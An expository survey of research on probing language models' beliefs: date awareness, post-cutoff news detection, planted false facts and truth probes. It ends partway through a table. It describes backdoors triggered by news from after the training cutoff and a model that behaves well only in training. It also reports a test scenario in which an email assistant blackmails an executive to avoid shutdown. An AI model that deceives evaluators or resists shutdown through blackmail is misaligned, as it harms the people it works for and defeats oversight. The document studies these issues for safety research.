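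In some reported sessions, Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, stated one year and reasoned from another. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post, describes a session in which the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the summary of its reasoning, the model placed that date in the future and treated the user's newsletter as fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, reports similar behavior when the model had live search results. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had called the search results "alternate reality or satire". According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy couldn't persuade the model of the date until it had internet access. These are anecdotes about one model, but in them the older year affected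 whether the model treated what it read as real, not just which verb tense it used.

To have two beliefs about the year, a model would have to use each year for a different set of tasks. For example, it might calculate ages from the prompted year but use the training year to decide whether an election is over. Nobody has shown that OLMo2 does this. The experiments show that one direction affects the tense of the next verb, but they don't connect either year to any other task.

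Smolin and Wilder predict a model's answers from a single inferred number. Using two numbers, which would suit a model with two beliefs, did not improve the predictions for the questions they studied. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a model has a belief about the date. With the system prompt from deployment in place, the auditor would ask how old somebody born in 1990 is, whether a passport that expires in 2025 is still valid and which Olympics come next. If one year predicts all the answers, the model has a belief about the date in a useful sense. OLMo2 1B would fail with just two questions, because with a prompt for 2058 it states the year as 2058 but its tense changes at 2030.

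Smolin and Wilder also distinguish between a model, which is a set of weights, and an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning the instance had written, so part of what we would call its belief belonged to the conversation. In OLMo2 1B, the prompted year belongs to the instance and the associative year to the weights. On present evidence, the best description of OLMo2 1B is that it has no single belief about what year it is. It is still unclear whether larger models like Qwen3.5 27B, whose tense often follows the prompt, have a single belief.

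The auditor should report the stated year together with the prompt that produced it, and test the model on the date-dependent tasks it will be used for. A correct answer to "what year is it?" is weak evidence that the model will do those tasks correctly.

### Recognising news from after the cutoff

A model could also keep track of the present by detecting events in its prompt that happened after its training data ended. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues asked language models whether events happened before or after their training data ended. They also fitted probes to the models' activations to make the same distinction, and the probes were right 90% of the time.

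They were concerned about backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Developers train and test a model mostly on text about past events, so a model that misbehaves only when it sees later news could pass every such test and then misbehave once people use it. The news itself would be the trigger, so an attacker would not have to get a secret phrase into the conversation.

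Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors triggered by headlines from after the training cutoff. Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was effective at removing these backdoors but did poorly against ones with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model. Adding a vector for the date to the activations changed how often the backdoor fired, which is some evidence that the models used information about dates. Price and colleagues take the results as initial evidence that standard safety training is enough to remove backdoors triggered by later headlines at the modest scale they tested.

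A model's ability to tell training data from deployment data matters even if nobody has planted a backdoor. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), this ability would let a deceptive model behave well only while it is in training. In the paper's experiment, an OpenAI model judged whether news articles could have been in its training data. Its answers cited its September 2021 cutoff and gave reasons, for example that a person in the article had held a different job before then. Developers can respond by including in their tests news from after the cutoff, or invented news that appears to be from after it.

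The probes may have scored 90% by detecting changes in newspapers' subjects and wording over the years. A headline that mentions vaccines and lockdowns is easy to date without knowing when any model was trained. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured such changes in three large collections of web text and found that document length, the mix of parts of speech, topics and meaning all drifted steadily over time. A classifier that saw only the words of the headlines might therefore do well too, as letter counts did for places, and the probes' score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

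Comparing two models with different cutoffs would be a stronger test. Suppose one model's training data ends in 2020 and the other's in 2022. For each model, a researcher fits a probe to separate headlines from before 2018 from those after 2024, then applies it to headlines from the years between. If the probes detect style, their readings should change at about the same date in both models, since the headlines are identical. If they detect whether a headline is from after the training data ends, the readings should change around 2020 in one model and 2022 in the other.

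Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, and that test wouldn't exclude it. A model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff, but also nothing about many obscure past events, such as most village fêtes of 1995. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal features in Gemma models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. One feature associated with "unknown" responds to phrases about missing information rather than dates, such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". A probe for the future could be detecting something similar. It would then misclassify obscure past events as future, and perhaps well-publicised future ones, like the 2028 Olympics, as past.

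Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2024 experiment, but later work makes this explanation more plausible. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) trained a non-linear classifier on internal activations to distinguish between text that a model had probably learned and text that it probably hadn't. The familiar examples were about well-known events, people and companies from before the model's release, so fame and date were correlated there too. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), the direction that separates seen from unseen material also recovers the order in which a model learned things.

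The best-controlled of these results comes from *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026). Its linear classifiers used a model's activations to predict, before the model produced any words, whether it knew the answer to a question. They reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58 and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. Probes can therefore easily detect unfamiliarity in current models without any reference to time.

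Unfamiliar names in future news would trigger a backdoor just as well as a sense of the date would. But the difference matters to an auditor who wants to know what year the model takes it to be, because a probe for unfamiliar events can't determine that.

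## False facts planted on purpose to test the probe

Testing a probe for the current year requires a model whose assumed year is already known, and nobody knows this for ordinary models. The same is true of most beliefs. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the belief in advance. If they teach a model that cakes should bake at 450°F, they know which statement a belief probe should mark as true, and they can compare the result with the original model, whose answer is 350°F. False facts work better for this than true ones, because a probe that tracked the truth instead of the model's belief would give the wrong answer.

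Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

### Four grades of falsehood and three ways to plant them

They sorted the facts by how much the model's existing knowledge stood in the way.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What the model already knows |
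|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | What really happened |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with it on inspection |
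| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

For each false fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, because a bare claim leaves out too much detail. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the length of the Earth's year has changed.

The easiest way to plant a fact is to put it in the system prompt. The researchers had Claude write 20 prompts for each fact, as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, a tool that changes the weights of a single layer so that a subject leads to a new object, such as "450°F" instead of "350°F". It handles only short statements, so they had to split each description into many.

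The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model wrote and then revised 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that all treated the false fact as true. Llama trained on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, make the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. For each fact, the synthetic text came to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80.

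### Using a planted fact and defending it

Two of the three measures of depth use only the model's behaviour. To test whether a model uses a planted fact elsewhere, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that depend on the fact without stating it. A model that had learned the wrong baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the planted fact or the truth, and ambiguous answers didn't count.

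Prompted models and SDF models used the planted facts widely, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. Edited models mostly didn't. One SDF model had been trained on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When debugging a trading algorithm, it cited the invented researcher credited with the discovery.

Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tasks. Asking the model directly is therefore a poor way to check whether the planting worked.

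The second measure is how firmly the model holds to the planted fact when challenged. In one test, the system prompt stated that the model had just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, or argue for four turns with a second model that disputed the fact.

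Across the planted facts, SDF models changed their answers only slightly under the challenging system prompt, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. For example, one planted fact was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. Under the challenging prompt, the SDF model repeated the false result with its invented details, and the prompted model gave the real one.

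Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on how often its answers agreed with the planted fact, and the model switched positions partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

A detailed web search result that contradicted a fact planted by SDF often changed the model's answer. On most kinds of fact, a search result that supported the false fact moved the original model about as far toward the false answer. So this weakness seems to come from how much the model relies on documents in its context, and its genuine knowledge has the same weakness.

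Egregiously false facts produced stranger results. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when criticising a text that contained it.

### Prompted facts pass the standard truth probe

The third measure is whether the model represents the planted fact the way it represents genuine facts it has learned. To test this, Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to the edited Llama's layer 35 activations at the last token of each statement.

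The training examples were 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts entities into 14 categories. A question might describe a Colombian airline and ask whether it is a company or a plant. The examples had nothing to do with the planted facts. The researchers also confirmed that the probe, like earlier truth probes, worked on simple true and false statements from other datasets.

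They then applied it to questions with one answer that matched the planted fact and one that matched the truth, such as an inverse cube law and an inverse square law of gravity. The implanted belief rate is the share of cases in which the probe classifies the planted answer as true and the real answer as false. Both conditions are needed because a probe that had merely become more inclined to classify statements as true would meet the first but not the second.

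The rate was high for SDF and also for prompting, except on the most egregious facts. So facts the model had only read in its system prompt passed the standard truth probe, even though the model often dropped them as soon as somebody challenged it.

For an auditor, this is the most important result in the paper. An auditor who ran only the probe could have reported that the prompted model believed Kansas had approved the amendment, and that report would have been of little use one message later. This is probably because the probe learned to separate right answers from wrong ones within a conversation, and once a system prompt asserts the planted fact, the planted answer is the right one for that conversation. Nothing in the training examples would teach the probe to distinguish "true" from "true according to this prompt".

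The paper's summary seems to contradict this, because it lists prompted facts among those whose internal representations differ from genuine knowledge. The difference appears in two other tests, though not in the standard one. In the first, a stricter probe, fitted to detect planted falsehoods, detected the prompted ones. In the second, the researchers applied the standard probe with the challenging system prompt in place, and its readings fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. The standard probe could therefore detect the change in the model's belief once it was challenged, but couldn't predict that change from the unchallenged conversation.

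An auditor can use this by taking the probe's reading twice, once in an ordinary conversation and once after challenging the model with a prompt about false training. The auditor should do the same with facts known to be true, since the prompt could lower the readings for everything.

The standard probe's readings also depend on the format of the question. On ordinary chat answers, the readings for planted facts were more moderate. The probe also gave a high rate for the original model, which had learned none of these facts, so it was simply less accurate on chat answers.

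### A probe fitted to catch planted facts

The standard probe could miss a real difference between planted falsehoods and true statements because its training data included no planted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on planted falsehoods labeled "false" to test whether any single direction could separate them from true statements. They call this adversarial probing.

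The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using the same document method for both, and also included 20 facts they hadn't planted. They fitted the probe to layer 15 using 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe could therefore flag a planted falsehood only by using something it had learned from other facts.

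The planted true facts are an important control. A hypothetical model fully believes everything it has learned, and its activations consist of only two numbers. One represents whether the model believes a statement, and the other represents whether the statement appeared in synthetic documents.

| Statement | Taken as true | In synthetic documents | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1 | 0 | true | 1 |
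| Ordinary falsehood | −1 | 0 | false | −1 |
| Planted falsehood | 1 | 1 | false | −1 |
| Planted truth | 1 | 1 | true | −1 |

The score is the first number minus twice the second, and a positive score means "true". The probe gets the first three rows right but labels the planted truth in the fourth row false, because it detects only synthetic text. Without the fourth row, it would seem to have exposed a false belief. No probe can get both of the last two rows right, because their activations are identical. If the adversarial probe succeeds in a real model with planted truths in its training data, it must have found some difference other than the presence of synthetic documents.

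The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods. It missed only ones planted by SDF: all of those dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it. When the researchers removed the planted truths from the training data, the probe caught more of the falsehoods from before the cutoff, as the toy example would suggest. It still missed two of them and all the later ones.

The three earlier events are stronger evidence that SDF can produce something like genuine knowledge. For the later events, SDF had little existing belief to overturn, because the original model already tended to favor the false version. The researchers had picked surprising real events, and in the false versions these events hadn't happened.

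Slocum and colleagues go a little too far in describing the missed facts as "linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge". A probe fitted on 59 other subjects can find only a direction that those subjects share with the one left out. A planted fact could still differ from genuine knowledge along a direction specific to that fact, which this test would miss.

### Surprise, narrow training and recency

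Slocum and colleagues point out that when the adversarial probe flags a fact, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, to see what a probe of this kind relied on. Some were features one would hope to find, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories and another to false claims about geography and history. Others responded to "what if" scenarios, or to things being normal or conventional.

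The features for normality may be a side effect of the documents, which use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. Language models tend to call a startling fact startling when they write about it. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the finetuned models often stated the planted fact. But the true facts came from the same kind of documents, so this explanation works only if the documents about false facts used such words more, and the comparison with web text doesn't show whether they did.

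Narrow training also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. For each model, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words decoded from the average difference included "culinary". An AI agent with access to such results was more than 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the model.

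If training adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, the score of a linear probe becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) = w \cdot h + w \cdot \delta$$

Every statement's score moves by the same amount. This shift can change a frozen probe's label from "false" to "true", but it can't change which of two statements scores higher. Fitting the probe on the edited model, as Slocum and colleagues did, also corrects for the shift. The shift is more likely to mislead an auditor who fits a probe on the original model and applies it to a finetuned one. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes the trace, but the model sometimes learns the intended fact less well.

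A planted fact is also always among the last things a model learned, and activations carry information about when a fact was learned. *Fresh in memory* trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another, and replaced every name with a random string so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from its earlier training. A linear probe then distinguished names in the first set from names in the sixth with about 90% accuracy, when tested on names that the model had seen in training but the probe hadn't.

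The signal mostly tracks the latest exposure. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the "most recent" end. The signal is also hard to remove. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, newly fitted probes still got about 63% right, where guessing gives 50%. Matching the two groups on activation size or on the model's confidence didn't remove the effect. When the researchers shuffled the labels, or mixed the sets from the start, accuracy fell to 50%.

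A probe trained to detect planted falsehoods might therefore be detecting recent learning instead. Planted truths also guard against this, provided the model learned them equally recently. The experiment in *Fresh in memory* used small models and artificial data, so it doesn't establish how strong the signal is in a large model. The model itself may also have access to information about when it learned something. After further training to identify which of two earlier stages a name came from, the model could do so with about 80% accuracy for names left out of that further training. The paper raises the possibility that a model could use such information to recognise planted beliefs and resist them.

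### Whether the planting worked

Researchers who plant a false fact in a model's training data can't be certain that the model came to believe it. If a probe then classifies the fact as false, either the planting failed or the probe is wrong.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss how to test detectors of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and deciding which is which depends on what the model believes. They argue that fine-tuning a model to have a known belief does not avoid this difficulty, because working out what a fine-tuned model believes is ultimately the same kind of problem as working out what any other model believes.

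They also give an example in which they think a prompt may have really changed a model's belief about what it was. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A prompt that told it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and neither did role-play scenarios from a well-known honesty test. In those scenarios, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to state its real identity.

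If so, the prompted models that passed the standard truth probe may have believed the planted facts until someone challenged them, in which case the probe was right at the time. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief don't include stability, so they don't rule this out. But an auditor usually wants to know what a model will do in later conversations, and detecting a belief that lasts only until the next objection doesn't help much with predicting that.

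Slocum and colleagues have several replies to the general objection, the best of which is that they don't rely on the probe alone. If a model uses 450°F in its oven code and defends that temperature in an argument, its behaviour is evidence of belief that doesn't depend on a probe. If the probe gives the same result, both results are more credible. If the behaviour itself is inconsistent, as with the inverse cube law, the sensible conclusion is that the planting partly worked. Depth of belief is a matter of degree, so neither "yes" nor "no" would be a correct probe result for that model.

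They can also compare SDF with known cases of pretence:

- Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did so convincingly on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.
- They put the models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. On subtle facts and events from before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the false fact far more often than the SDF model did.
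- They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told it to pretend. Without that prompt, the model no longer sided with the planted facts.

In the last experiment, even training a model to act out a belief didn't produce the belief. By contrast, when every document in SDF training opened with a warning that its contents were false, belief fell only for the egregious facts. These comparisons make simple role-play an unlikely explanation for the SDF results, but they don't rule out that a model recognises the tests and hides its disbelief in all of them. Teaching models about SDF beforehand didn't weaken the planted beliefs, but those models may have been unable to hide anything or had no reason to.

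Another reply is to read the model's written reasoning, as Cooney did to verify hidden beliefs before testing lie detectors. Smith and colleagues accept this as sound for current models, but note that it provides labels only for thoughts the model writes down. A detector that passes the test might therefore be detecting the writing, and might fail on a model that has the same thought without writing it down.

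The objection shows that planted facts are not perfect ground truth, but they can still expose a bad probe. If a model uses a planted fact in its work, defends it and treats it as true in several languages, a belief probe that classifies the fact as false has a serious problem. Classifying it as true is weaker evidence that the probe is good, because a probe can also classify facts supplied in a prompt as true.

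### An attempt to make prompted facts stick

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever fact its prompt contained. They trained the model on synthetic documents about many false facts. Before each document, they put its fact in a special tag in the system prompt. After training, they put a new fact in the tag and used the model as a normal chatbot.

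An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, this belief rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. All these facts came from one generator. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% with 100 training facts to about 60% with 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact in about 90% of cases but usually mentioned the prompt, so its belief rate was at most 20% and it was mainly following the tag.

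Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model, with a method that needs no true or false labels. A Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. It multiplies the activation $h_\ell$ by a fitted matrix $J_\ell$, which approximates the effect of layer $\ell$ on the last layer, and then applies the model's own final step $U$ for turning activations into word scores:

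$$\text{scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

They counted how many of the ten top-scoring words were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" (in English or Chinese). These are the average counts over layers 16 to 28, just after the model has read the fact in the tag:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | that fact | 0.006 |
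| SDF on one fact | a false fact planted in another model | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged facts | true | 0.010 |
| Trained on tagged facts | false | 0.013 |

By this measure, the new model hardly distinguishes a tagged falsehood from a tagged truth. Refitting the lens for each trained model made no real difference. But the training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The model may have become more likely to treat statements in system prompts as true, whether or not they are tagged, or words like "false" may just come up less in its activations.

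The new model again held the false fact less firmly under challenge than the internal reading suggested. After two rounds of push-back, it still held the fact in 47% of conversations, far above the original model's 0.6% but below models that had learned the same fact through SDF. The lens also couldn't predict which facts the model would give up. Its AUROC for separating facts the model never held from those it sometimes held was 0.47, about the same as guessing.

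A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model held the fact, rose to 55%, and the lens's AUROC rose to 0.79. But this training rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

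Ordinary SDF also had a side effect. When asked whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Models that had learned a single false fact through SDF averaged 34%, compared with 12% for the model trained on tagged facts. A model with one planted belief can therefore classify unrelated things differently from the original, which makes it a less clean test case for a probe.

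Sutradhar and Roger hoped that auditors could use the tag to change what a model believes about its situation. They tested this in a scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The larger model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the scenario was a real deployment. The difference is too small to show an effect, and they don't claim that the model believed the statement.

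## Probes for true and false statements when the wording or the task changes

Slocum and colleagues' truth probe gave less clear readings when the planted facts appeared in ordinary chat answers instead of multiple-choice ones. Truth probes have had trouble with such changes from the start. When a probe fails on new material, the model may lack the belief, or the probe may have learned something other than truth.

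### From labelled statements to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". About half were true. They trained small neural networks as probes to classify each statement as true or false from the activations of Facebook's OPT-6.7B at the statement's last token. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and most did fairly well.

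Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the two sentences probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the probe learns to give extreme values, however unsure the model is. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers still have to decide which group of statements is true. According to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum post, Burns and colleagues often reported accuracies above 80%,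 but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model they tested that shares the basic design of today's chatbots.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that models represent truth along a single direction, because a linear probe fitted on one set of statements often works on another. Garg tested how much of this transfer the wording of the statements could explain, using a classifier trained only on their letters and words. The classifier did no better than guessing on most of the datasets, but it was right 97 to 99% of the time on number comparisons, so a probe fitted and tested on those comparisons reveals little about the model. When Garg trained the classifier on number comparisons and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean, its accuracy was 49%, while the published probes reached 97%, so the probes must have used something beyond the wording in this case.

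The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a simpler change, negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model, and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy over three late layers.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
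|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most results in the middle column are worse than chance. The probes in the last column were also trained on the original version of every test statement and on negated statements about the other subject, but this didn't help much.

They also tried the method of Burns and colleagues on simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. In two of three layers, the non-linear probes had learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained the negation. A probe that assigns 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one is perfectly consistent and has a loss of 0, but it is right only half the time.

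### How negation can reverse a reading

An accuracy of 37% is stranger than one of 50%, because the probe still separates true from false to some extent but gives the wrong answer. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation with two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and another that tracks it in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones.

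Suppose an activation consists of just these two numbers. Write $\tau$ for 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and $p$ for 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The activation is then $(a\tau, b\tau p)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two signals. In affirmative sentences both numbers rise and fall with truth, so a probe that takes the difference between the average true and average false activation has weights proportional to $(a, b)$. Its scores are

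$$\text{affirmative: } (a^2 + b^2)\,\tau \qquad \text{negated: } (a^2 - b^2)\,\tau$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, every false negated statement scores above every true one.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the two signals across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. With $b^2 = 0.38$ and $a^2 = 0.10$, negated statements get scores with the wrong sign, and a probe fitted on affirmative sentences about cities indeed had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions were equally strong. By the middle layers the general direction was stronger, and the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated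 sentences.

A probe trained on too early a layer can therefore score perfectly on held-out sentences but fail when "not" is added to them. This may not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. They probed the last layers, where the general direction should already dominate, but their model was older and their probes were non-linear.

### Typos, translations and Yoda

All these tests apply a frozen probe to new sentences, so a failure could mean either that the probe is bad or that the model no longer represents the fact clearly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead fitted new probes after each change of wording. If a refitted probe also can't separate true statements from false ones, the information is harder to find in the activations.

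They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). To measure how far each version was from the model's training text, they used its average perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. If the four tokens of a sentence have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is 2.8. A typo that cuts one of the 1/2s to 1/1,024 raises the perplexity to 13.5. Using OLMo's public training text, the researchers confirmed that statements with low perplexity contain phrases that are common in that text.

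For each readout, they plotted AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of the dataset, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 0 would mean that unusual wording does not lower AUROC. They tested linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True), a method that asks the model whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers, without using activations.

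On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three readouts scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. They all got worse as the wording became more unusual, and the slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear one and −0.64 for P(True). The decline also appeared on three sets of benchmark questions, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The slopes can be compared only within one analysis, because the non-linear probe's slope on MMLU is −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another.

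To test whether the decline came from facts the model barely knew, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly. The AUROC was higher throughout but fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. A probe may therefore fail to read a fact after the wording changes, even if the model answers the benchmark question correctly. However, Llama answered these questions in their ordinary wording and may not have been able to answer the garbled versions.

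The fall in P(True) suggests that the model often couldn't judge the reworded statements. If the model gets worse at judging a statement after rewording, a probe that shows less knowledge may be right. Some changes also destroy information. For example, enough typos in a city's name will leave any reader unsure which city it is.

Translation and negation didn't follow the line. Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did, while negation affected neither. The negation result helps to interpret the earlier failures. At least in this newer model, true and false negated statements are easy to separate, but a probe fitted on affirmative sentences fails on them.

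### Correct answers to different kinds of question

Changing the task hurts probes more than adding "not" to a statement does. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets: two on general knowledge, two on reading comprehension, one on biology and two on mathematics. They used a language model to mark the answers, then fitted a linear probe on each dataset to tell correct answers from mistakes.

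The probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but mostly failed elsewhere, and the ones for biology and mathematics were isolated. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weights. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where transfer worked well. Across all pairs, higher similarity went with a smaller loss from transfer, with a correlation of 0.59.

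"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these directions. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and even a pair with a cosine of 0.3 would be much closer in direction than chance predicts. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Azizian and colleagues' main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.017.

They also fitted sparse probes, whose training penalises every weight that isn't 0, and found that most pairs of probes for different tasks shared less than 15% of the positions they used in the activation. This is weaker evidence that the probes read different signals than it looks. If two positions carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the other, so two probes can read the same signal from different positions.

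A plot of the activations shows a simpler reason for the failures. The tasks formed separate clusters, and these were much farther apart than the right and wrong answers were. Fitting one probe on six tasks and testing it on the seventh still led to a large drop in performance, as did searching for the best combination of the six separate probes.

Detecting whether a model's own answer is right is also a different task from detecting whether a given statement is true. A probe on the model's own answers can succeed by detecting uncertainty or a hard question, and uncertainty about a sum may look quite different from uncertainty about the name of a river. Poulis and colleagues found better transfer between distant subjects with given statements. A probe fitted on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities.

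Probe performance fell more when the task became harder than when the subject changed. One test used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe fitted on two-city versions of these statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, while a probe fitted on five-city lists reached 0.82. With only two cities, the model can compare facts without counting, so the two tasks may need different computations.

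Even putting a question before a statement changes the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities, a probe fitted with the question was almost at right angles to one fitted without it, and probes fitted without it did much worse on the new prompts in some layers. But the question also let probes fitted on one-step sums transfer almost perfectly to those facts. A probe fitted on bare sentences will probably lose some accuracy on a chatbot, where nearly every statement answers a question.

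### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes can only classify a statement as true or false, but models are often given claims they have no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, created such claims using invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No training text could have supported this sentence or its negation, so they label it "neither".

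In a hypothetical example, a model stores two numbers, its support for a statement and its support for the negation, and two probes each read only one of them.

| Statement | Support for | Support against | Probe reading "for" | Probe reading "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 1 | 0 | true | true |
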